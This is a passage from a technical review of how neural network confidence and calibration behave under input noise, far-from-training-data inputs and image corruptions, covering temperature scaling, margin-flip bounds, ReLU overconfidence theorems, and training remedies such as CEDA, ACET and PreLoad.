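The earlier *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found the same collapse in two other networks, and found that the favoured classes did not simply follow the class frequencies of the training data. This seems to conflict with the account of Kang and colleagues, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks, since a network can give nearly equal probabilities to all classes and still rank the same class slightly ahead every time. The collapse is evidence against the zero-mean shift, because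 purely random shifts would not keep pushing different images towards one class.

In the 2017 study, adding noise of up to ±0.1 to each pixel (on a 0-to-1 scale) cut the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, from 89.9% to 44.0%. People's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%.

### Calibration error by noise level

Experiments are needed to tell whether logits shrink enough to keep confidence in line with accuracy. In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on clean CIFAR-100 images for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), then applied it unchanged to test images with five levels of Gaussian noise.

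| Gaussian noise | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.79% | 9.43% |
| Level 1 | 25.36% | 22.50% |
| Level 2 | 39.25% | 34.88% |
| Level 3 | 48.77% | 43.00% |
| Level 4 | 51.67% | 45.34% |
| Level 5 | 55.53% | 48.71% |

The fitted temperature removes 11% to 13% of the error at every level, so the remaining error grows almost in proportion to the original error. At level 5, the remaining error is almost certainly overconfidence. If so, the mean confidence exceeds the accuracy by about 49 percentage points and must be at least about 0.49. A network that had reverted to a constant output over 100 equally common classes would have a confidence of 0.01, so any shrinkage here fell far short of what calibration required.

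These figures probably overstate the problem for a well-fitted temperature. An ECE of 9.43% on clean images is high compared with the 1% to 2% that Guo and colleagues reached on most of their image datasets, and a better fit would start from a lower error. The error would still grow with noise, because a temperature fitted on clean images contains no information about the noise.

### An exact condition for a flip

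The first-order analysis is only an approximation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a condition that holds for any classifier, any number of classes and any change to the input. Let $z$ be the logits of the clean image, $z'$ those of the changed image, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the displacement. If the label flips, then

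$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let $a$ be the class predicted for the clean image. If the label flips, some other class $b$ has $z'_b \ge z'_a$.
2. Rewrite this as $0 \ge z'_a - z'_b = (z_a - z_b) + (\Delta_a - \Delta_b)$. Class $a$ led every other class by at least $m$, so $z_a - z_b \ge m$, and therefore $m \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a$.
3. The right-hand side is at most $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2}$.
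4. The sum $\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2$ includes only two of the squared entries of $\Delta$, so it is at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$.

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the margin is 3, so a flip requires a displacement of at least $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$. The displacement (−1.5, 1.5, 0) has exactly that length and makes the first two logits equal at 2.5, so the constant $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be made smaller. A displacement this long may still not cause a flip, since raising every logit equally preserves their order. Temperature scaling divides both the margin and the displacement by $T$, so the condition is unchanged.

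Kalita and Singh turn this into a rule for certifying predictions from the clean margin alone. They chose six mild changes: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, Gaussian noise with $s = 0.01$, a light blur, and JPEG compression. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, they recorded $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest displacement any of these changes caused. They took the 951st smallest of these values as the threshold and certified any new image with a larger margin. If the new image comes from the same distribution, the probability that the rule certifies it and one of the six changes then flips its prediction is at most 5%.

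The guarantee held comfortably in all 84 runs. At the 5% setting, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped. The network was right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the rest. The rule's drawback is that it certifies few images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 it certified only 1.2%, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at most 0.8%. None of the certified corrupted images flipped, but the guarantee doesn't formally cover them because noise violates the assumption of a shared distribution.

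### When checking for flips adds information

If noise can leave confidence high while making labels fragile, a natural remedy is to change the image slightly and check whether the predicted label stays the same. Kalita and Singh asked when this test reveals errors that can't be detected from confidence alone. They applied six changes to each image, then averaged the share of changes that kept the label the same with a measure of how little the confidence moved. They compared this consistency score with ordinary confidence in 201 evaluations of convolutional networks, transformers and small ensembles, on three sets of natural images and one of retinal scans.

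The effects of the changes differed greatly and were not proportional to their size. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the brightness change moved the images about seven times as far as the noise did, but it flipped only 2.8% of the labels, compared with 6.1% for the noise. On the retinal scans, noise of the same strength flipped 21.9%. The formula for the margin shift leads us to expect this, since a change matters only to the extent that it lines up with the gradient.

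On clean images, the consistency score did worse than confidence in every family of networks. The measure was again the AUC, the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. For the convolutional networks with fixed, pretrained features, confidence scored 0.876 and consistency 0.819. The gap was smaller for 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, where confidence scored 0.920 and consistency 0.904. Consistency also required seven passes through the network instead of one. Temperature scaling did not change the comparison, since scaled confidence also scored 0.876.

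The flip condition helps explain the result, because whether a label flips depends on the margin and the displacement, and the clean output already contains the margin. Consistency can therefore add information only if, among images with the same clean logits, the displacement differs between right and wrong predictions. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the displacement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUC was 0.515, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.5 expected by chance.

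A prediction can be stable but wrong. On the retinal scans, the convolutional networks were right about 63% of the time, yet on average more than 91% of their labels stayed the same after each change. This was partly because some conditions were rare in the training data but not in the test data, so the networks consistently predicted the common ones. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then correctly classified only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the changes.

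Noisy images gave the opposite result. The 14 CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident on images with Gaussian, shot, speckle or impulse noise, with mean confidence 0.38 above accuracy. On these images, consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUC. Blurring the image was the best single test, with an AUC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Across all 19 kinds of corruption tested, adding consistency to confidence helped most where the networks were most overconfident, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

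The two-class example shows why. If the clean margin is 4 and the noise shifts it with a standard deviation of 8, two noisy inputs can both end up with a margin of 8, one after a shift of +4 that kept its label and the other after a shift of −12 that flipped it. At $T = 2$ both have a confidence of 0.98, but only 73% of such inputs have kept their label, and 68% of their predictions are right. Blurring can separate the two inputs when the logits can't, because it removes part of the noise. A label that came from the image tends to survive blurring, while one that came from the noise tends to flip back.

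The benefit is hard to obtain in practice. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combination of consistency and confidence on labelled images with the same corruption, it raised the AUC under noise by 0.13. The gain was 0.067 when they fitted it on the other kinds of noise, 0.009 on clean images, and 0.002 on every other family of corruption. An engineer therefore needs labelled examples of similar noise to benefit, and could also use those examples to refit the temperature.

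Adversarial inputs are designed to make a network's confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's loss while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The table gives the AUC for telling clean images from attacked ones, averaged over the 14 networks. Feature movement is how far the network's last internal features move under the same six changes.

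| Budget per pixel | Confidence | Consistency | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

An AUC below 0.5 means attacked images usually have higher confidence than clean ones. At the largest budget this is true of almost every pair, so a system that relies on high confidence would favour the attacked images. Consistency outperformed confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment. Consistency under random noise alone was a poor test here, scoring only 0.061 at the largest budget, probably because these attacks push images so far past the decision boundary that weak noise rarely brings them back.

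This attack was not designed to evade the consistency check. Kalita and Singh also tested one that was, on four of the networks, by adding a reward for keeping the new label stable under the six changes. With a strong reward and a budget of 4/255, the AUC of the consistency score fell to 0.09, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions, down from 98%. With a weaker reward, it changed 70%, and the AUC was 0.67. They tested only this one way of combining the two aims, so a better-designed attack might both change most predictions and evade the check.

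## Confidence far from the training data

The gradient at a clean image predicts how weak noise will change the margin, but it does not predict the effect of perturbations that move the input far from the training data. The network had no training examples there, so its confidence depends on how its architecture extrapolates the logits.

### Why random noise leaves the data manifold

How much of the noise lies off the data manifold depends on the manifold's dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is, roughly, the number of independent ways an image can change and still belong to the set. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so doubling the radius gives 4 times as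 many neighbours if $d = 2$ and about 67 million times as many if $d = 26$.

"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" estimates the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet at 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours the method uses, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. The estimates for CIFAR-10 are 13 to 26, compared with 3,072 pixel values. When tested on artificial images from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, the method gave estimates of around ten.

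Noise added to a point on a manifold has a tangent part, which runs along the manifold, and a normal part, which points away from it. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) isolates the tangent part by subtracting the noise's component along each normal direction. Independent Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, so the tangent part makes up $d/D$ of the expected squared length, where $d$ is the manifold's dimension and $D$ is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet, even the higher estimate of $d$, 43, gives a fraction of 0.03%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 3.9, while its tangent part has a length of about 0.07.

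The exact dimension is uncertain. Pope and colleagues themselves call the manifold hypothesis controversial, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates from about 8 to 85 for the same set of handwritten 1s. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the estimated dimension differs between classes, which fits a collection of manifolds better than a single one. Even with a dimension of 85, though, 89% of random noise's squared length would lie off the manifold, because the digit images have 784 pixels.

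### Noisy, foreign and unbounded inputs

"Far from the training data" can mean three different things, and a method that handles one may not help with the others.

A noisy photograph is just off the manifold and keeps its correct label, so a classifier's confidence on it can be well or badly calibrated. Many such changes barely affect the output. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (2026) shows that with $C$ classes, at most $C-1$ independent directions change the output probabilities to first order. For a ten-class digit classifier with 784-pixel inputs, at least 775 independent directions have no first-order effect. Moving a digit along these directions makes the image steadily noisier while the classifier keeps giving the original class a high probability. That confidence is justified as long as the digit stays legible.

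A sharp photograph of a class absent from the training data may still lie close to the manifold of natural images. Every label the classifier could assign would be wrong, so the best a system can do is reject the image. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured a mean confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images.

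In the remaining case, an input moves without limit in one direction, for example when every pixel value is multiplied by ever larger numbers. The result soon stops being a valid image, but the inputs to a classifier of sensor readings or financial records may have no fixed upper limit. This is the only one of the three cases with a general theorem.

### Why confidence tends to 1

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns ReLU networks, which apply the function $\max(0, t)$ between layers. The argument has four steps.

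1. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of these choices, the whole network reduces to one affine function, $z = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix and $a$ is an offset. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with one affine function each. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convolutions, residual connections, and average or max pooling all preserve this structure.
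2. Take almost any input $x$ and follow the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is therefore $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$.
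4. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, then for almost every $x$ one class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its probability tends to 1.

The condition on the rows is weak because it fails only if the logits of two classes have identical slopes throughout a region. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

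A fixed temperature does not change the limit. With two classes, write the gap in the last region as $\delta\alpha + b$. The confidence reaches a value $t$ when

$$\alpha = \frac{T \log\frac{t}{1-t} - b}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the confidence reaches 99.9% at $\alpha = 6.9$ for $T = 1$, and at $\alpha = 13.8$ for $T = 2$. If $b$ isn't zero, the ratio of the two distances isn't exactly 2, but it approaches 2 as $t$ approaches 1. Homogenization still holds at each point on the ray, but the confidence reaches the same level further out. For any finite $T$, the entropy tends to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so a system with any confidence threshold below 1 eventually accepts the input.

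Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques operating on the classifier's output can't identify these inputs, which seems too strong. The conclusion holds for any rule that treats higher confidence as safer, including every ordinary rejection threshold. But logit margins far from the training data grow larger than any in the held-out data, so a rule that also rejected abnormally large margins would catch these inputs. It would help little with out-of-distribution photographs, whose margins are often within the normal range.

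Unbounded confidence isn't inevitable for classifiers in general. In a radial-basis network, each training example $x_l$ contributes a bump to the logits that fades with distance:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from every example, all the logits approach zero, so the probabilities approach $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

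$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. For ten classes with $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Setting $T = 2$ halves $A$ and lowers this only to 2.50. Here temperature matters little because distance already does the work. In 2018, Hein and colleagues described getting a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

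### Do real images reach that far?

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can be moved only a limited distance along a ray. An image with one fully white pixel can't be scaled up at all. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, and they test how much of the effect remains within the permitted range.

In one experiment, images of uniform random noise were each multiplied by the smallest $\alpha$ that gave a confidence of 99.9%. The median $\alpha$ was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. The scaled images were then clipped to the range from 0 to 1. On each of the four networks, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. With $\alpha = 8.1$, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the images are mostly white with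 coloured speckle. They are still valid inputs, and a camera with a badly set exposure might produce something similar.

The proof does not apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded, but networks can still be overconfident on images far from the training data. The effect is weaker with less extreme noise. On blurred noise images with their contrast restored, the CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825, which is lower than on real test images but far above the 0.1 of a uniform guess.

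This seems to conflict with the finding of Kang and colleagues that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards a cautious constant. Part of the explanation is that their finding concerns the input's direction, whereas the theorem concerns its distance from the origin. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$. Suppose a noise image produces logit gaps ten times smaller than those of a photograph of the same overall brightness. The network is then much less confident on the noise image, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but scaling that image up tenfold makes its gaps as large as the photograph's.

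The figure of 0.825 is harder to explain this way because those noise images were not scaled beyond the normal range. Perhaps the blurring gives the noise enough large-scale structure for the later layers to respond to.

### Networks with normalisation layers

Many newer networks don't satisfy the theorem's first premise because they use layer norm. For each input, layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. This division isn't affine, because the standard deviation depends on the input. It also removes the effect of scale, since doubling all the activations doubles their standard deviation too.

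Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that everything computed after a layer norm stays bounded, so the confidence can't tend to 1. Batch norm, which is common in convolutional networks, doesn't bound activations in this way. It rescales them using averages collected during training, so at test time it is a fixed affine function and the theorem still applies. The theorem therefore covers a standard ResNet, but not vision transformers that apply layer norm just before the output layer, as they normally do.

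Bounded logits can still give high confidence. After layer norm, a vector of 512 features has length $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can be as large as 22.6, ignoring offsets, which would give a confidence above 0.999999999. With layer norm, however, the gap levels off along a ray, so dividing it by $T > 1$ now lowers the limiting confidence. For example, a two-class gap that levels off at 6 gives a limit of 0.998 at $T = 1$ and 0.953 at $T = 2$.

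Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. A single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set, whereas without one the expected output grows without bound for some training sets. They also prove that no single bound covers all the networks with layer norm that minimise the training loss, so the guarantee depends on which of these networks gradient descent reaches.

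Their experiments on small, finite networks agree with the theory. In one, they trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins, then tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in the training set. Networks with layer norm explained 50% of the variance and those without it explained 31%, although all performed about equally well on proteins within the training range. But these networks predicted numbers rather than class probabilities, and Ziomek and colleagues stress that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

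For ordinary noisy images, the choice of normalisation may matter much less. Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks with layer norm, batch norm and no normalisation. Ziomek and colleagues' theory suggests that this is because, in very high dimensions, the response is nearly constant for inputs of modest size, even though most such inputs are already unlike the training data. Without layer norm, outputs would explode only for larger inputs.

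### Training for low confidence on noise

Since no temperature can fix the limit, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images. Some are photographs with their pixels shuffled, and the rest are uniform random values. CEDA then blurs all the noise images and restores their contrast. On the photographs, the network minimises the usual log loss. On the noise, it minimises the logarithm of its own confidence, which is lowest when it gives every class the same probability.

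The stronger method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first searches near each noise image for a version with higher confidence. The search takes 40 steps of projected gradient descent and may change each pixel by up to 0.3. The network then learns to give low confidence to that image. The table gives the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
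|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. CEDA removed the overconfidence on the noise it trained on, but a search still found nearby images with a confidence of almost 1. ACET removed most of this remaining overconfidence. Both methods also helped with house numbers, which look quite unlike CIFAR-10 photographs. They made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose images share the textures and composition of CIFAR-10. Training a network to have low confidence on noise doesn't lower its confidence on kinds of animals missing from its training data.

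The theorem also applies to ACET, because it still produces a ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, the median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 with ACET, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. ACET did much better when the scaled noise images were clipped to the valid image range. Only 3.4% of them then kept a confidence above 95% on the CIFAR-10 network, down from 99.9%, but 50.2% still did on the network trained on house numbers.

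### Changing what happens at infinity

Other methods change the limit itself. One is to treat the network's weights as uncertain and average the predictions of many plausible networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) analyses this approach for two classes. Far along a ray, each network's confidence approaches 1, but different networks can favour different classes. Suppose that at scale $\alpha$ the logit gap across networks is Gaussian with mean $2\alpha$ and standard deviation $\alpha$. In the limit, 97.7% of the networks give one class probability 1 and the other 2.3% give it probability 0, so the average confidence is 0.977. Temperature doesn't change this limit, because each network's confidence approaches 1 at any finite $T$. As *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points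 out, the limit is below 1 but can be far from 1/2.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead combines the classifier with a second network that detects unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves that the combined model's confidence falls as the input moves away from the training data.

Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and computes its logit from the squares of the network's last internal features, with positive weights. The logit of an ordinary extra class would grow only linearly, like those of the other classes, and could be smaller than one of theirs. Suppose there is one feature $G$, an ordinary class has the logit $2G$, and the extra class has the logit $0.1G^2 - 5$. At $G = 5$, the ordinary class has the larger logit, 10 compared with −2.5. The extra class overtakes it at $G \approx 22$, and at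 $G = 30$ the extra class's logit is 85 and the ordinary class's is 60. Temperature scaling divides both logits by $T$, so the crossing point stays the same. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class eventually has the largest logit in almost every direction.

PreLoad also trains the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. To test PreLoad, Rashid and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar inputs that also passed. The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The far-away inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000, and the realistic column averages results over six sets of unfamiliar images and noise. Outlier Exposure trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on the same miscellaneous images.

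| Method | Far-away inputs accepted | Realistic inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs, and its error bar of 20 points is what one complete failure and four complete successes would give. Without the squared features, protection far from the training data therefore appears to depend on chance. On realistic inputs, the squared features add nothing measurable, and the improvement comes from the miscellaneous images. Outlier Exposure and the Gaussian mixture confirm that far-away inputs and realistic inputs are separate problems, since each method handles one far better than the other.

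### Off-manifold training for language models

A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so text can be perturbed even though it has no pixels. Small changes to an embedding can move it off the manifold of real text. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used this to train BERT, a language model, to classify texts. BERT contains layer norm throughout, so its logits can't grow without limit, but it was still overconfident on text unlike its training data.

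Their method adds two terms to the training loss. The off-manifold term moves each embedding a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the loss and rewards high-entropy predictions there. This assumes that the direction points away from the manifold. The on-manifold term moves an embedding a tenth as far, towards another training example, and blends the two labels in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2019) had earlier taken a similar on-manifold approach to images, using a generative model to produce realistic examples that fall between classes.

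On a task with 20 newsgroup topics, Kong and colleagues cut BERT's ECE from 11.6% to 4.4%, while temperature scaling cut it to 8.2%. They then mixed in film reviews as foreign texts and scored how well low confidence picked them out, from 0 to 100. BERT scored 21.7, temperature scaling 32.6 and the full method 63.9. Removing the off-manifold term lowered the full method's score to 43.9. The score covers only confidence thresholds up to 0.5, so a method can improve its score by lowering its confidence on foreign texts, even if the ranking of texts stays the same. This probably explains much of the gain from temperature scaling.

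When the foreign texts came from five newsgroup topics held out of training, the full method scored only 9.7, compared with 6.6 for temperature scaling. As with CIFAR-100, foreign inputs that resemble the training data are the hardest to detect. If the off-manifold step is too short, the altered embeddings stay close to real text and the model becomes underconfident on ordinary inputs, but if it is too long, the training has little effect on how the model handles the foreign texts it receives.

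## How calibration changes as inputs are corrupted

Fog, blur, sensor noise and heavy compression can change an image a great deal while leaving it recognisable. No general theorem predicts how confident a trained network will be on such images, so researchers measure it by fitting the temperature on clean data, corrupting the test inputs by increasing amounts, and comparing confidence with accuracy at each level.

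### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by a team at Google and DeepMind, introduced the approach that later studies followed. The team applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested classifiers of handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA and advertising records. The advertising data came from a competition run by the company Criteo to predict whether a user will click on an advert. The team corrupted these records by replacing categorical entries with random ones, and varied the probability of replacement.

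The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over the corrupted versions of each dataset, so a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile. The team built the ensemble by training ten networks from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities.

| Data | Quartile | ECE, unscaled | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
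| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Lower | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Scaling reduced calibration error at every quartile on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it beat the ensemble at the lower quartile, where the corruption did the least damage. But scaling removed a smaller share of the error as the error grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median error by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet it lowered the three quartiles by a nearly constant amount (0.026, 0.030 and 0.035), while the unscaled error nearly tripled from the lower quartile to the upper.

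This happens partly because a fixed temperature can lower confidence only so far. With two classes, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 changes the confidence on an input with logit margin $m$ from $1/(1+e^{-m})$ to $1/(1+e^{-m/2})$. The drop is largest when $m$ is about 2.1, where confidence falls by 15 percentage points. A temperature of 2 therefore can't remove more than 15 points of overconfidence from a two-class network, however inaccurate the network is. With ten classes the limit is 41 points, and a prediction reaches it only if the other nine classes have equal logits.

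The log loss gives scaling more credit, because it penalises confident mistakes so heavily. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, the unscaled network had a log loss of 2.36, which is worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess over ten classes. Scaling lowered it to 1.69 and the ensemble to 1.54. (The paper's table prints these log-loss quartiles in reverse order.)

On Criteo, by contrast, temperature scaling made the ECE, the Brier score and the log loss worse at every quartile, so an engineer who expected this kind of corruption would have done better not to scale the network. The ensemble's ECE was also slightly worse than the single network's, although its Brier score and log loss were better.

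### Higher entropy on foreign images

One finding from the same benchmark favours temperature scaling. On photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 networks with temperature scaling gave predictions with higher entropy than any other method, including the ensemble. This is compatible with the method's weaker results on corrupted images, because a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

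The effect doesn't hold for every kind of data. For a network that sorted newsgroup posts into ten topics, scaling did not noticeably raise the entropy on posts from ten other topics. On handwritten digits rotated or shifted sideways, scaling had a worse Brier score than every other method except the unscaled network.

### Satellite images under cloud

Seven years later, with larger pretrained networks, the results for temperature scaling are mostly the same or worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used untrained random filters. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder to label satellite and aerial images, and fitted its temperature on 400 clean images per dataset. They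 then added cloud and shadow, sensor noise, or blur from satellite motion.

The table gives averages over four datasets before scaling, with each corruption at strength 3 of 5.

| Corruption | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud and shadow | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

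Almost every classifier became overconfident, and more so as the corruption grew. Calibration on clean images barely predicted this. The rank correlation between an encoder's ECE on clean images and its ECE under cloud at strength 3 was 0.07.

Under the same cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE of the satellite encoders from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the photograph encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. The effect was larger for some individual encoders. Scaling lowered the ECE by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and raised it by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, a photograph encoder. It raised the ECE for 10 of the 16 encoders.

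Under corruption, the satellite encoders were much worse calibrated than the photograph encoders, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. This may be because the satellite encoders' features changed less. Lehmann and colleagues compared each encoder's features before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the images relative to one another is unchanged. The satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photograph encoders about 0.61. If the features barely move, the logits barely move either, and the classifier's confidence stays about the same. This is the opposite of the shrinking response that Kang and colleagues found, and it would have the opposite effect on calibration.

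The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across 15 encoders. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, has features that move little (0.79), yet it made fewer confident errors than any other encoder in the analysis. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the type of training image may not be the cause.

Overconfidence would do less harm if wrong predictions still had lower confidence than right ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether they did by discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. They also measured how much larger the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage was than it would be under a perfect ranking, which puts every wrong prediction last. The difference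 rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under cloud at strength 3. Temperature scaling could not have repaired much of this, because it barely changes the ranking.

### Street scenes, unnamed conditions and conflicting media

Scaling did better on street scenes. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They averaged the probabilities of five networks and fitted one temperature on 50 clean street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. They then corrupted each test image with Gaussian noise, blur, extra brightness, JPEG compression or fog.

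| Test images | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.377 | 0.326 |
| Mild corruption | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| Strong corruption | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.756 | 0.653 |

The clean temperature improved both scores at both strengths. Oddly, mild corruption hardly changed the unscaled ECE but more than tripled the scaled one. The log loss shows no such jump, and scaling lowered it by 0.050, almost exactly as much as on clean images. This may be because Kirscher and colleagues compute the ECE for each image and then average. If fog made the networks less confident without much loss of accuracy, scaling would make them underconfident on foggy images while leaving them overconfident on noisy ones, and both errors would add to the average.

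Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, also reports that scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0002 to 0.0074 in all four conditions tested. Virdee does not name the dataset or the conditions, so the result is weak evidence.

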